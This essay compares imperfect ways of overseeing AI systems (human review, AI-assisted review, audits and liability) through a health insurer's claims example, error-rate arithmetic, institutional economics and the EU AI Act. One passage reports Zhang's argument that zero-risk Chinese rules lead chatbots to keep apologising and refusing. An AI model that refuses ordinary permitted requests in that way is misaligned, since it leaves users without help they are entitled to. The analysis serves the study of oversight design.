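# Choosing Among Imperfect Ways of Overseeing AI: Human Review, AI-Assisted Review, Audits and Liability

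## Four ways to oversee an AI system, and how each can fail

Oversight of artificial intelligence means the arrangements people use to catch, correct or discourage harmful behaviour by AI systems. An oversight regime is one such arrangement together with the people, rules and payments that make it work. Engineers and psychologists studied the same problem for decades in aviation, nuclear power and factory automation. The problem now also arises in hospitals, banks, insurers and public offices, where software makes or prepares decisions about individual people.

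Four kinds of oversight are common in company practice and legislation. In human review, a person checks an AI system's output or action and can stop or change it. In AI-assisted review, an AI system screens, criticises or ranks outputs, and a person decides some or all of the cases. In an audit, someone outside the responsible team periodically examines a system or company and reports to a third party. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, which gives whoever bears that duty a reason to prevent the harm.

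All four make mistakes, so showing that one of them does is little reason to reject it. Economists use the term "nirvana fallacy" for rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. It is more useful to compare how well the four work in practice, but that takes more detail than writers on the subject usually give. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and found that researchers tend to invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the machine.

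### One insurer and 100,000 claims

Suppose a health insurer lets an AI system decide 100,000 claims a year. The system reads the claim, the policy and the medical file, then approves or refuses payment. About 2% of its decisions, or 2,000 a year, are wrong because it either refuses to pay for a treatment the policy covers or pays for one the policy excludes. Nobody at the insurer knows in advance which decisions are wrong. In one of them, the system refuses to pay for a knee operation that the patient's policy plainly covers.

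Under human review, a claims handler checks the file before the letter goes out. The handler has the same information the system had, plus the system's answer, and perhaps a few minutes to review them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they judge it necessary, and adds that intervening takes both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. A handler with no medical training may not see that the refusal is wrong, and a handler whose manager counts files per hour may see the mistake and sign anyway. Handlers may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

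AI-assisted review puts a second model between the first one and the handler. It reads all 100,000 decisions and forwards the doubtful ones with a note on what looks wrong. Handlers can then spend half an hour on a file instead of three minutes. But if the second model passes the knee refusal, no person looks at it. The danger is greatest when the two models were trained on similar data, because they may then make mistakes on the same files. If they do, the second model will catch fewer of the first one's errors than its own accuracy suggests.

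An auditor checks the system once a year, or once before it goes live. Suppose the audit firm draws 1,000 past decisions at random and compares them with the policy wording. If it judges every file correctly, it will find about 20 wrong decisions, but there is only a one in a hundred chance that the sample includes the knee refusal. The audit is therefore unlikely to help this patient. It can, however, show that the system misreads a clause about joint surgery, and the insurer can then correct that error for everyone who claims next year. The insurer usually picks and pays the auditor, who works largely from records the insurer keeps.

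Liability starts with the patient, who has to suspect that the refusal was wrong, complain, and perhaps sue. A court then hears evidence from both sides, far more than a handler or auditor would gather on a single claim, and may order the insurer to pay. This can take years. Liability also catches only some of the errors. If half of the 2,000 errors are payments the insurer should not have made, no claimant has reason to complain about those, and many patients who are wrongly refused will accept it. A defendant may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm it is liable for, though this is less of a worry with a large insurer than with the small firm that may have sold it the software.

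### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A check on the insurer's decisions can produce a miss, by letting a faulty decision through, or a false alarm, by stopping or sending back a sound one. The number of each depends on the reviewer and on the base rate, which is the share of decisions that are faulty before any review (here 2%).

Take a reviewer who is right 95% of the time on faulty decisions and 95% of the time on sound ones, and who looks at everything:

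| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions | 1,900 | 100 (misses) | 2,000 |
| Sound decisions | 4,900 (false alarms) | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,800 | 93,200 | 100,000 |

The reviewer stops 4,900 sound decisions and 1,900 faulty ones, so 72% of the stops are mistakes. This happens because there are 49 sound decisions for every faulty one, so stopping 5% of the sound decisions produces more stops than catching 95% of the faulty ones. With this reviewer, the two kinds of stop would be equally common if 5% of decisions were faulty. At lower rates, most stops would be false alarms.

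Whether this is a bad result depends on what happens after a stop. If the insurer gives each stopped file a second, more careful look, errors fall from 2% of all decisions to about 0.1% of those that pass, but 4,900 of the second looks are unnecessary. If a stop simply reverses the decision, review raises the number of wrong outcomes from the AI's 2,000 to 5,000.

The same arithmetic explains much of the appeal of AI-assisted review. If the reviewer in the table is a screening model and handlers read only the files it stops, they read 6,800 files, 28% of which are faulty. A person who finds a fault in about one file in four has more reason to stay alert than one who finds a fault in one file in 50. However, handlers never see the 100 faulty files that the model misses.

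Reviewers can also trade one kind of mistake for the other. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, models checking with signal detection theory, which separates two things that a single accuracy figure runs together. Write H for the share of faulty items the checker catches and F for the share of sound items the checker wrongly stops, and let z convert a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty from sound, is

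d′ = z(H) − z(F),

and the criterion, the checker's general reluctance to stop anything, is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The reviewer in the table has a d′ of about 3.3 and a c of zero. If the same reviewer, equally good at reading files, became more reluctant to stop decisions and stopped only 1% of sound ones, H would fall to about 83% on the theory's usual assumptions. The reviewer would miss roughly 335 faulty decisions and stop 980 sound ones. Even if every stop reversed a decision, there would be about 1,300 wrong outcomes, fewer than the 2,000 without review.

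A catch rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer, since someone who stops every decision catches all 2,000 errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that tests that score only the errors caught reward suspicion, and it recommends planting true but surprising statements among the errors and scoring those as well. The best threshold for stopping a decision depends on the base rate of errors and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a miss and a false alarm harm the insurer's customers equally, the reviewer should stop a decision only when the contents of the file are more than 49 times as likely to accompany a faulty decision as a sound one. If a miss does ten times as much harm, a ratio of about five is enough. A full comparison of the regimes therefore has to include the harm from each kind of mistake as well as the number of mistakes.

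### Preventing, detecting, correcting and deterring

The knee patient would like the insurer never to send the refusal. If the insurer does send it, somebody should notice and correct it, and the insurer should have a reason to make fewer such refusals in future. The word "oversight" loosely covers all these different jobs.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) proposes a distinction between control and oversight. Control is operational, happens before or during use, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, remedy them, or create incentives against future ones. Manheim and Homewood call the two together supervision. An oversight regime in the broad sense corresponds to supervision in their terms, and some of it is what they call control.

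| Regime | When it acts | Who pays for it | What it mainly does | Manheim and Homewood's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Before the decision takes effect | The insurer, in wages; claimants, in delay | Prevents | Control |
| AI-assisted review | Before the decision takes effect | The insurer, for software and fewer handlers | Detects, so that a person can prevent | Control, if it can hold a decision back |
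| Audit | Before release or periodically | Usually the company under audit | Detects faults in the system | Oversight |
| Liability | After harm | The claimant at first; the insurer if it loses | Deters, and corrects some cases | Oversight |

The categories depend partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. One can describe the inspector as part of the line, which then has a person in the loop, or as an outsider who rejects bad products after the line has made them. The same goes for the claims handler. Manheim and Homewood say management must choose a description and document it. That seems right, but it leaves the distinction less sharp than the definitions suggest.

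The distinction is still useful because control has to act before the harm is done, while audit and liability can come later. But they depend on someone being able to reverse the harm or compensate for it. An insurer can repay money, but it can't undo two years of pain when walking, and Manheim and Homewood consider after-the-fact methods insufficient for disasters that kill people. They also observe that oversight can't prevent anything by itself. The auditor who discovers the misread clause prevents next year's refusals only if the insurer changes the system, which is an act of control.

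Deterrence is the hardest of the four to observe. If the prospect of lawsuits leads the insurer to test its system more thoroughly before release, the benefit is wrong refusals that never happen, and these don't appear in court files. Manheim and Homewood argue that failures can also warn other firms if they become known, and they see this as a strong reason for public policy not to allow undisclosed accidents when a regime relies on such warnings. But firms have an incentive not to look very hard for their own failures.

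When no better measure is available, the same paper suggests multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If the handler looks at every claim, catches 95% of the errors and always corrects them, human review scores 95%. An equally accurate auditor who samples 1,000 claims scores just under 1%. This comparison is informative about individual patients but misleading about audits, which work mainly by leading to changes in the system. The measure also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who stopped every claim would get a perfect score.

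### Where the law already requires them

The main example of human review is Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires companies that provide systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing and border control. The article doesn't specify a miss rate or false-alarm rate, and it neither requires nor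 prohibits an AI screener.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and some accounts, including that of Chaturvedi and colleagues, still give that date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. One reason was that technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026. Systems already on the market before the new dates must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

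Even then, the high-risk rules probably wouldn't apply to the insurer in the example. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked classifications, puts claims management in health insurance outside the high-risk category, on the grounds that checking a claim against a policy differs from assessing a customer's risk or setting a price. AI systems that set health premiums are high-risk, as are those that recommend whether a public office should grant unemployment benefit. The Commission published its general guidelines on classification as a draft in May 2026, so the boundary of the category could still change.

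An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require annual compliance audits by an independent third party, starting on 1 January 2028. It applies to developers of the most capable AI models with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as a first and reports civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The duty would fall on the company that trained the model underlying the insurer's system, if that company is large enough, and not on the insurer. The auditor would check compliance with the Illinois law, not decisions about knees. California's two audit laws of September 2026 similarly define a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, as Xinhua's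 *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports.

Liability does not require a statute about AI. An insurance policy is a contract, and an insurer that refuses a valid claim breaks it and owes the money, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. But if few patients sued, and an insurer that lost in court only had to pay late what it already owed, a wrongful refusal would cost it very little. When few patients sue, the incentive to pay valid claims therefore comes almost entirely from the interest, legal costs and damages that a court adds.

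## Why real institutions should be compared with each other, not with an ideal

The case for comparing institutions with each other comes from a dispute among economists in the 1960s. In 1964, Ronald Coase complained that his fellow economists described the best possible system and neglected how the available ones would work in practice. He allowed that thinking about an optimal system can suggest improvements, but considered its general influence harmful. Cole (2013), in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, quotes his conclusion that we choose between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures". Coase thought real decisions are usually modest, such as whether to reorganise an agency or amend one provision of a statute. An AI equivalent would be whether to require a second reviewer for one class of decisions.

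Coase also gave economists a common measure for such comparisons, transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other party, bargaining, and enforcing the agreement. *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) uses the example of a cattle-raiser whose herd strays onto a neighbour's crops. If bargaining cost nothing, the two would agree on a fence or a smaller herd whenever that was worth more to one of them than it cost the other. Two neighbours may be able to bargain at almost no cost, but a software company and its two million customers can't, so they need some other arrangement, which will have costs of its own.

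### Demsetz's case against Arrow

The nirvana fallacy gets its name from the economist Harold Demsetz, whose *Information and Efficiency* (1969) criticized Kenneth Arrow for taking a "nirvana approach". Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) had argued that free enterprise spends too little on research because inventors can't fully insure against failure and rivals can copy much of what they discover. Any number of people can also use knowledge once someone has it, so any price above the cost of passing it on discourages some worthwhile use. Arrow concluded that optimal spending would require the government, or some other body not run for profit, to finance research.

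Demsetz found three fallacies here, the first being the belief that the grass is always greener on the other side. Arrow had examined the market and found that it fell short, but nobody can tell from examining only the market whether government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, a sympathetic chapter from a free-market think tank, compares this mistake to a skating judge who watches one contestant and gives the prize to the other.

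Demsetz's complaint is a little unfair to Arrow, whose last two pages discuss the alternative. Arrow asks how a government would decide how much to spend and how it would encourage efficiency, admits that the calculations would be difficult, and cites an argument that officials are biased against risky projects. But Demsetz is right that Arrow doesn't reconsider the original conclusion in light of these problems.

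In AI oversight, this fallacy can favor either people or AI. Suppose someone learns that the insurer's system gets 2% of claims wrong and proposes bringing back the clerks. If the clerks used to get 4% wrong, the change would raise the number of errors from 2,000 to 4,000 a year. Someone else learns that claims handlers miss a third of the system's errors and proposes replacing them with a second AI model. To judge that proposal, we would have to compare the handlers' miss rate with the second model's on the same files.

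Demsetz called the second mistake the fallacy of the free lunch. Arrow had described an ideal economy with a market in "commodity-options", contracts to deliver a good only if a particular event occurs. A farmer could sell one contract to deliver wheat if the rains are good and another to deliver wheat if they fail, and would then know the year's income in advance. With such contracts for every good and every event, people would share risk optimally. The real economy has few of them, and Arrow counted this as a shortcoming. Demsetz argued that contracts cost money to write, sell and enforce, and that an economy isn't inefficient for lacking them if they would cost more than people gain by shifting the risk.

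The argument depends on the cost exceeding the gain, which Demsetz only supposed. The Fraser Institute chapter goes further and calls the missing contracts a market success, on the grounds that markets eliminate whatever costs more than it is worth. But whether the cost exceeds the gain has to be measured, and the absence of a market is poor evidence that it does.

The insurer can at least try to compare the cost of review with the harm it would prevent. Half an hour of careful review on each of 100,000 claims takes 50,000 hours, which costs $2 million a year at $40 an hour. Even if handlers caught and corrected all 2,000 errors without making new ones, each correction would cost $1,000. If the average error does $300 of harm, the insurer should leave most of them uncorrected, and a critic who points to those errors hasn't shown that the oversight is bad. If the average error does $5,000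 of harm, the insurer should spend more on review.

The remaining fallacy Demsetz identified is assuming that people could be different. Arrow observed that insurance weakens the motive to avoid the loss, which economists call moral hazard. A fully insured owner takes less care to prevent fires, so insurers refuse some risks and cover others only in part, and risk-sharing falls short of the ideal. Demsetz accepted these facts but objected to calling the result inefficient. Careless policyholders are a cost of providing insurance, much as employees who slack off when nobody is watching are a cost of hiring. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it is too expensive to dig up, and no one calls mining inefficient for that reason. Calling the insurance market inefficient means comparing it with one whose policyholders stay careful when insured, which is not an available alternative.

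Human review of AI is easier to idealise than the other regimes. Rules may be written as if handlers read the five-thousandth file as carefully as the first, even though 49 files in 50 are sound and the machine's answer is already on the screen. The provision on automation bias in Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly reflects this problem, but being aware of a bias may not remove it, and the value of human review depends on how handlers behave in routine work. Audit rules are unrealistic in the same way if they assume that auditors are unaffected by who pays them.

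### Williamson's test

Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, turned the criticism into a test called remediableness. An existing arrangement counts as inefficient only if someone can describe a feasible alternative and put it in place with an expected net gain. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson says the concept has massive consequences for public policy because it requires "feasible, implementable solutions".

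The requirement to put the alternative in place extends Demsetz's argument by adding the cost of the change to the comparison. Even Demsetz left this cost out of a famous 1967 article, which argued that private property tends to replace common property because shared resources are expensive to manage. Cole points out that Demsetz examined at length the cost of turning an unregulated commons into a regulated one, on the unrealistic assumption that every member of the group must consent, but did not try to estimate the cost of turning a commons into private property. Cole calls the article a perfect example of the nirvana approach, which Demsetz condemned two years later. For an insurer that wants to replace claims handlers with annual audits, the costs of the change include rewriting contracts, training auditors, and the errors that get through in the meantime.

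In the same lecture, Williamson explains why one large firm can't do everything that several small firms do, and more, a problem that bears directly on human review. If the large firm left each unit alone and intervened only where coordination brought a gain, it would never do worse than the separate firms and would sometimes do better. Williamson argues that nobody can enforce the promise to intervene only when it helps. The owner controls the accounts and can shift profits, and carelessness comes to light late and is hard to prove.

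Adding a person to an AI system can make its decisions worse. People often assume it can't, by the same reasoning, because they expect the person to leave sound decisions alone and reverse faulty ones. The insurer's AI and its 95%-accurate reviewer together did worse than the AI alone when every stop reversed a decision. The reviewer's errors caused this, not a broken promise, but an insurer that gives handlers authority to overrule the system and then counts their files per hour has a problem much like the one Williamson describes.

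### Komesar and the cost of taking part

Demsetz and Williamson say what to compare but give little help in predicting how an institution will perform. Neil Komesar, an American law professor, proposed looking at who takes part in an institution and what taking part requires of them. He mainly compared markets, the political process and courts. In *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism* (2013), Shaffer explains that Komesar considers all three imperfect because participation in each is biased. Buyers and sellers have unequal information, organised groups sway legislators, and lawsuits take time and money that some people don't have.

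Participation in markets, politics and courts gets harder as more people are involved and the subject becomes more complicated. When a market is working badly, that is therefore often a sign that politics and courts would have trouble with the same problem. Someone who looks at a single institution will miss this. Cole describes the result as cycling, in which a market failure leads to a government programme, the programme fails, and its failure leads to calls for a return to the market.

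Komesar's criticism of Richard Epstein, another law professor, illustrates this. Epstein wanted courts to compensate property owners for a much wider range of regulations. Cole reports that Komesar granted the idea had much merit, but replied that courts could hear only a small fraction of the resulting claims, and that a judiciary large enough to hear them all would be a different kind of institution. Most property owners might be better off putting up with the legislature's mistakes. Courts would face a similar limit with AI. If half of the insurer's 2,000 errors are wrongful refusals and every affected patient sued, the courts would receive 1,000 new cases a year from one company's errors.

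Comparing real institutions with each other is most useful when harms differ in how they are spread. Suppose an AI billing system overcharges two million customers by $3 each. Few will notice, and checking the bill takes more than $3 worth of anyone's time, so customers don't switch to a competitor. The company has $6 million at stake and each customer has $3, so the company is far more likely to lobby. Komesar calls this minoritarian bias, the excessive influence of a few people with a lot at stake. Nobody will sue alone over $3. A class action can pool the claims, but a lawyer first has to discover the overcharge. An auditor who looks at 1,000 of these customers' bills will find it on every one, so two million people don't each have to check their own. Audits therefore have an advantage here if someone orders them, but whether the law requires them is also a political decision in which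 the company has more at stake than any customer.

Now suppose the same $6 million of harm falls on 20 patients, at $300,000 each, because the insurer's system misreads the records of people with a rare disease. An audit sample of 1,000 claims may well include none of them. Most policyholders never hear of the problem and pay slightly lower premiums, so voters may tolerate it. Komesar calls this majoritarian bias. Shaffer's example is American security policy after September 2001, when the majority had justified fears and minorities bore the worst of the measures. But each of the 20 patients has good reason to hire a lawyer, and a court will look closely at an individual file. Liability does comparatively well in such cases unless the patients can't prove the cause or the defendant can't pay. Steven Shavell's model comparing liability and regulation includes these conditions.

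### The argument applied to AI

Legal scholars have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) finds all three of Demsetz's fallacies in AI policy. Zhang's examples of "the grass is always greener" are the beliefs that people are more reliable than machines and that governments control risk better than companies do. The example of the free lunch fallacy is China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which Zhang says set a zero-risk standard for what chatbots may produce and so lead them to keep apologising and refusing. Zhang also argues that proposals to give language models a legal duty to tell the truth assume that people could be different, since the models learned their carelessness from human writing.

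Zhang's best example is policies that require an AI system to explain its decisions more fully than any person could. A human official satisfies the law by giving plausible reasons, which may not be the real ones, while critics fault the machine for being a black box. If the insurer's clerks never had to give more than a one-line reason for a refusal, that is the realistic baseline for the machine. It may still be worth holding both to a higher standard, but that needs a separate argument.

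Other examples are weaker. Zhang argues that human feedback can make AI models worse, citing the subjectivity of the people who rate answers and the historically inaccurate pictures that Google's Gemini produced after its developers tried to make it more inclusive. By Demsetz's standard, Zhang should compare models trained on human feedback with models trained without it. The OpenAI paper that Zhang cites on the raters' subjectivity includes that comparison, and its raters preferred the answers of the model trained on feedback even when it was about a hundredth the size of the other. Zhang also doesn't measure what the Chinese rules cost users. And a footnote cites Ben Green, a researcher on public-sector algorithms, as finding that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argued that they can't.

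Zhang relies on Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai's *Algorithm vs. Algorithm*, an article in the *Duke Law Journal*. Coglianese and Lai argue that government already runs on algorithms of a kind, in the habits of individual officials and the procedures of agencies, courts and legislatures. Officials tire, forget and have prejudices, and groups of them fall into groupthink. Coglianese and Lai therefore want public offices to judge case by case whether a digital system would improve on what their staff do now. This is a sound use of the method. It doesn't imply that machines usually do better than people, and it leaves open how well the two work together, which is the harder question for oversight.

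Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), do the same for government. They examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and ask whether each fits the harm it is meant to address and whether the techniques and agencies it needs exist. An audit for "trustworthiness", for example, requires agreement on what to measure and a regulator with staff who can measure it. They also argue that safety, fairness, accuracy and privacy will conflict when a rule is meant to secure all of them together. Zhang cites this work as grounds for doubting government, but it is at least as useful to someone designing an audit law, since it identifies what the law would have to provide.

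### Does the method favour the status quo?

Williamson's test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants change, because the existing arrangement passes unless they can show that a better alternative is feasible. This is a serious drawback for a new technology, where the evidence that an alternative works often comes only from trying it. Companies that already deploy AI systems also hold most of the data a challenger would need. Political resistance can also make a good alternative count as infeasible, and the existing arrangement then passes because people resisted changing it.

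A partial reply is that every arrangement, including the one in use, has to meet the same standard. An insurer that reviews nothing has chosen a regime with 2,000 errors a year and should have to defend it. Trials also help. A regulator who can't show that audits would reduce wrongful refusals everywhere can order them at ten insurers and compare the results with those at ten others. Such a trial is feasible under Williamson's test even when a national scheme isn't. The objection about politics is harder to answer. Analysts can report separately what would work if adopted and what is likely to be adopted, so that a lobby's strength doesn't count as evidence against a policy.

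Writers have often used this method to argue against government, but it can also favor government. McGinnis and Stippich (2024) apply the nirvana fallacy to antitrust remedies and suggest that the market, though far from perfect, may be the better institution. Williamson (2005), in *Why Law, Economics, and Organization?*, argues that public bureaus are the best choice for some tasks, such as foreign affairs, despite their weak incentives and expensive procedures. Williamson also faults California policymakers for restructuring the state's electricity supply with too much trust that markets would run smoothly and too little thought about contracts and investment.

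Zhang makes a similar assumption. After listing the weaknesses of government, such as scarce expertise and slow reactions, Zhang writes that AI companies "under sufficient market forces" will reduce the risks of their systems "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". The preprint supports this only with an earlier article by Zhang. The published version adds a book on competition whose subtitle refers to "free market mythology", which makes it an odd source for the claim. Zhang does say that self-regulation works "sometimes", and mainly when users can see the improvement and want it. But that condition fits a chatbot that gives silly answers much better than an insurer's system, whose wrongful refusals are seen only by the patients concerned. Zhang doesn't examine how often market forces are sufficient, and so on this point commits the grass-is-greener fallacy in favour of companies.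 Zhang also says that the essay doesn't challenge the conclusion of any specific proposal, and it is best read as a list of questions for regulators that companies should have to answer too.

### The need for facts

Shaffer admires Komesar's framework but calls it "empty" without study of how real institutions operate in particular settings. An analyst who follows it will compare audits with lawsuits, but must look elsewhere for data on how many faults auditors find. Without that data, the analyst will rely on prior beliefs, and the comparison will look more rigorous than it is.

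Shaffer became much more cautious about recommending interpretations of trade law after studying a dispute firsthand. The United States had banned shrimp from several Asian countries because they didn't require trawlers to use devices that let sea turtles escape. From America, this looked like a conflict between trade and the environment. In Thailand, Shaffer interviewed officials, activists and marine biologists and visited the nesting beaches. People there lived on less than a dollar a day and had reason to steal turtle eggs, and luxury hotels for Western visitors had destroyed nesting grounds. Someone drafting a rule on human review might also become more cautious after spending a few days with claims handlers.

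Shaffer raises other difficulties. The framework explains behaviour mainly by incentives, but organisations also have habits and ways of seeing problems that persist when incentives change. It is also static, whereas when one institution is given a task, the others react. For instance, an insurer facing more lawsuits may rewrite its policies to exclude more treatments. Analysts can add such effects, but each one makes the analysis harder to use for someone with a deadline. It can even be unclear whether bias favours the few or the many. Economists usually blame protectionism on small groups with a lot at stake, yet free trade can impose severe losses on a few people to benefit many.

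The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule agrees that the choice between institutions depends on facts, but thinks that social science can't deliver them in time. Vermeule therefore recommends one simple rule for all cases: judges should follow the plain text of a statute and leave ambiguities to agencies or legislatures. A general requirement of human review for high-risk AI looks like a rule of this type, adopted before anyone knows where review works. Such rules are easy to apply, but choosing one still requires a guess about how well the institutions will perform. William Eskridge, another legal scholar, accused Vermeule of "agency nirvana", an idealised view of the agencies that would resolve the ambiguities.

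Shaffer modestly defends Komesar's approach as a framework for organising evidence, not a theory that makes predictions, and as an improvement on criticising one institution at a time. *The Limits of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2018) compares it to the checklists surgeons use to catch lapses, but grants that it is messier and won't produce faultless policy. This description also fits AI oversight, where the framework can help an analyst remember false alarms and the cost of switching, but the numbers have to come from elsewhere.

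### Better by what measure?

A comparison also needs a criterion, and scholars in this tradition disagree about which to use. Cole favours economic welfare. Komesar leaves the goal open and asks only how each institution would change the way that goal is pursued. Shaffer sides with Komesar, arguing that people have too many different priorities for one goal to suit every policy.

Accuracy is the obvious criterion for AI, but the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price show in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that correcting errors is only one of the reasons to involve a person. A person may also be there to respect the dignity of someone affected by a decision, to make the decision legitimate by giving reasons, to bear responsibility for it, to keep a system running when the software fails, or to slow the system down on purpose. Even if an AI screener and a claims handler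 were equally accurate, each getting 500 decisions a year wrong, a patient who has lost coverage for an operation may still care a great deal about being able to explain the case to someone with the power to change the answer.

Human review should still be compared with the alternatives. Otherwise, its defenders could cite dignity or responsibility whenever its error rates compared badly. Both depend on conditions that an investigator can check. Handlers respect a patient only if they read what the patient wrote. They are responsible for a decision only if they had the time and authority to decide otherwise; without these, they merely take the blame for a decision that the insurer and its software made. A handler with three minutes per file and a quota probably meets neither condition. Few patients would want to appeal, so offering them an appeal to a person who has an hour might do better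 on dignity, and cost less, than having handlers sign all 100,000 files.

People disagree about how much accuracy to give up for things like a hearing before a person. Some would treat a hearing as a right that no saving can override, at least for decisions about liberty or medical care. Others would weigh it against the additional errors or delay. Comparing institutions can't settle that disagreement, but it can help estimate how many errors and how much delay hearings would add. If guaranteeing a hearing means 300 more wrong refusals a year, both sides should know that before they choose.

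## Two economic models of fallible oversight

Shaffer complains that a comparison of institutions is empty without facts. Two economic models from the 1980s help show which facts to collect. Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz asked how an organisation should combine reviewers who make mistakes. Steven Shavell asked when courts do better than regulators at making companies take care, given that courts miss some of the harm and regulators know less than the companies do. Neither model is about AI, but the first closely fits human and AI-assisted review, and the second covers liability and the kind of safety requirement that an auditor might check.

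### Two reviewers and one decision

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz imagine an organisation that must accept or reject projects, some good and some bad. Each reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂, and tells colleagues only yes or no. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if two reviewers both approve it. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and either can approve it.

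If the reviewers' errors are independent, both approve a project with probability p². At least one approves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which equals p(2 − p). Now replace the projects with AI outputs, and suppose that each reviewer misses 20% of faulty outputs and wrongly stops 5% of sound ones, so that p₂ is 0.20 and p₁ is 0.95. For the insurer with 100,000 decisions a year, 2,000 of them faulty, the results are:

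| Arrangement | Faulty outputs that pass | Sound outputs stopped | Misses a year | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% | 400 | 4,900 |
| Both must approve | 4% | 9.75% | 80 | 9,555 |
| Either may approve | 36% | 0.25% | 720 | 245 |

Requiring both reviewers to approve removes four-fifths of the misses but nearly doubles the false alarms. Letting either reviewer approve almost eliminates false alarms but lets through 80% more faulty decisions than a single reviewer would.

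To choose between the two arrangements, the insurer only needs to consider the files on which the reviewers disagree, because both arrangements treat all other files the same way. The reviewers disagree on 32% of faulty decisions (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) and 9.5% of sound ones (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), which makes 640 faulty files and 9,310 sound ones. Requiring both approvals stops all of these, and accepting either approval passes them all. Requiring both is therefore better if a miss does more than about 14.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. In general, it is better when

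α·x₁·p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − α)·x₂·p₂(1 − p₂),

where α is the share of outputs that are sound, x₁ is the loss from stopping a sound one, and x₂ is the harm from passing a faulty one.

If the insurer's AI improved until only 0.2% of its decisions were faulty, a miss would have to do about 148 times as much harm as a false alarm to justify the second approval. So better AI weakens the case for requiring two approvals, unless the remaining errors are much more harmful.

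The EU rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match is a both-must-approve arrangement. AI-assisted review often needs only one approval. When a screening model reads every decision and handlers read only those it stops, a faulty decision goes out if either the model or the handler passes it. If both had the error rates above, 36% of faulty decisions would go out, compared with 20% if handlers read everything alone. Giving handlers more time per file would help, but could not bring the miss rate below the model's own 20%. An insurer that wants AI to reduce misses as well as labour and false alarms has to let the model stop decisions that a person has already approved, or have people read some of the files that the model passes.

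### What extra reviewers cost

If review were free, a single reviewer would never be the best choice in this model, except in a tie. The 400 misses and 4,900 false alarms of one reviewer lie exactly halfway between the figures for the two-person arrangements, so one of those arrangements must do at least as well. Cost changes this. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz count how many reviews each arrangement needs. In a hierarchy of n reviewers, the next one sees a project only if all the earlier ones approved it, so the expected number of reviews is

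1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p).

For a polyarchy, 1 − p replaces p, because the next reviewer sees only what earlier reviewers rejected. In a committee, everyone reviews everything.

The insurer would need 193,500 reviews a year if both reviewers must approve a decision, 106,500 if either can approve it alone, and 200,000 with a committee of two. Requiring two approvals takes so many reviews because most decisions are sound, and the first reviewer passes most of them on to the second.

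Suppose each review takes three minutes and costs $2, and each file that the reviewers finally stop gets a half-hour look that costs $20 and always finds the right answer. The cheapest arrangement then depends on how much harm the average error does:

- Below about $190, the insurer should not review at all.
- From $190 to $270, it should let either of two reviewers approve.
- From $270 to $895, it should use one reviewer.
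- Above $895, it should require both to approve.

These thresholds would change with wages and error rates, and it is optimistic to assume that the second review is perfect. But the thresholds show why an insurer could reasonably use one handler for small bills and two for major surgery.

Delay also matters. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a committee can be faster than a hierarchy because its members work at the same time. A patient waiting for an operation may prefer the committee even though it uses slightly more labour.

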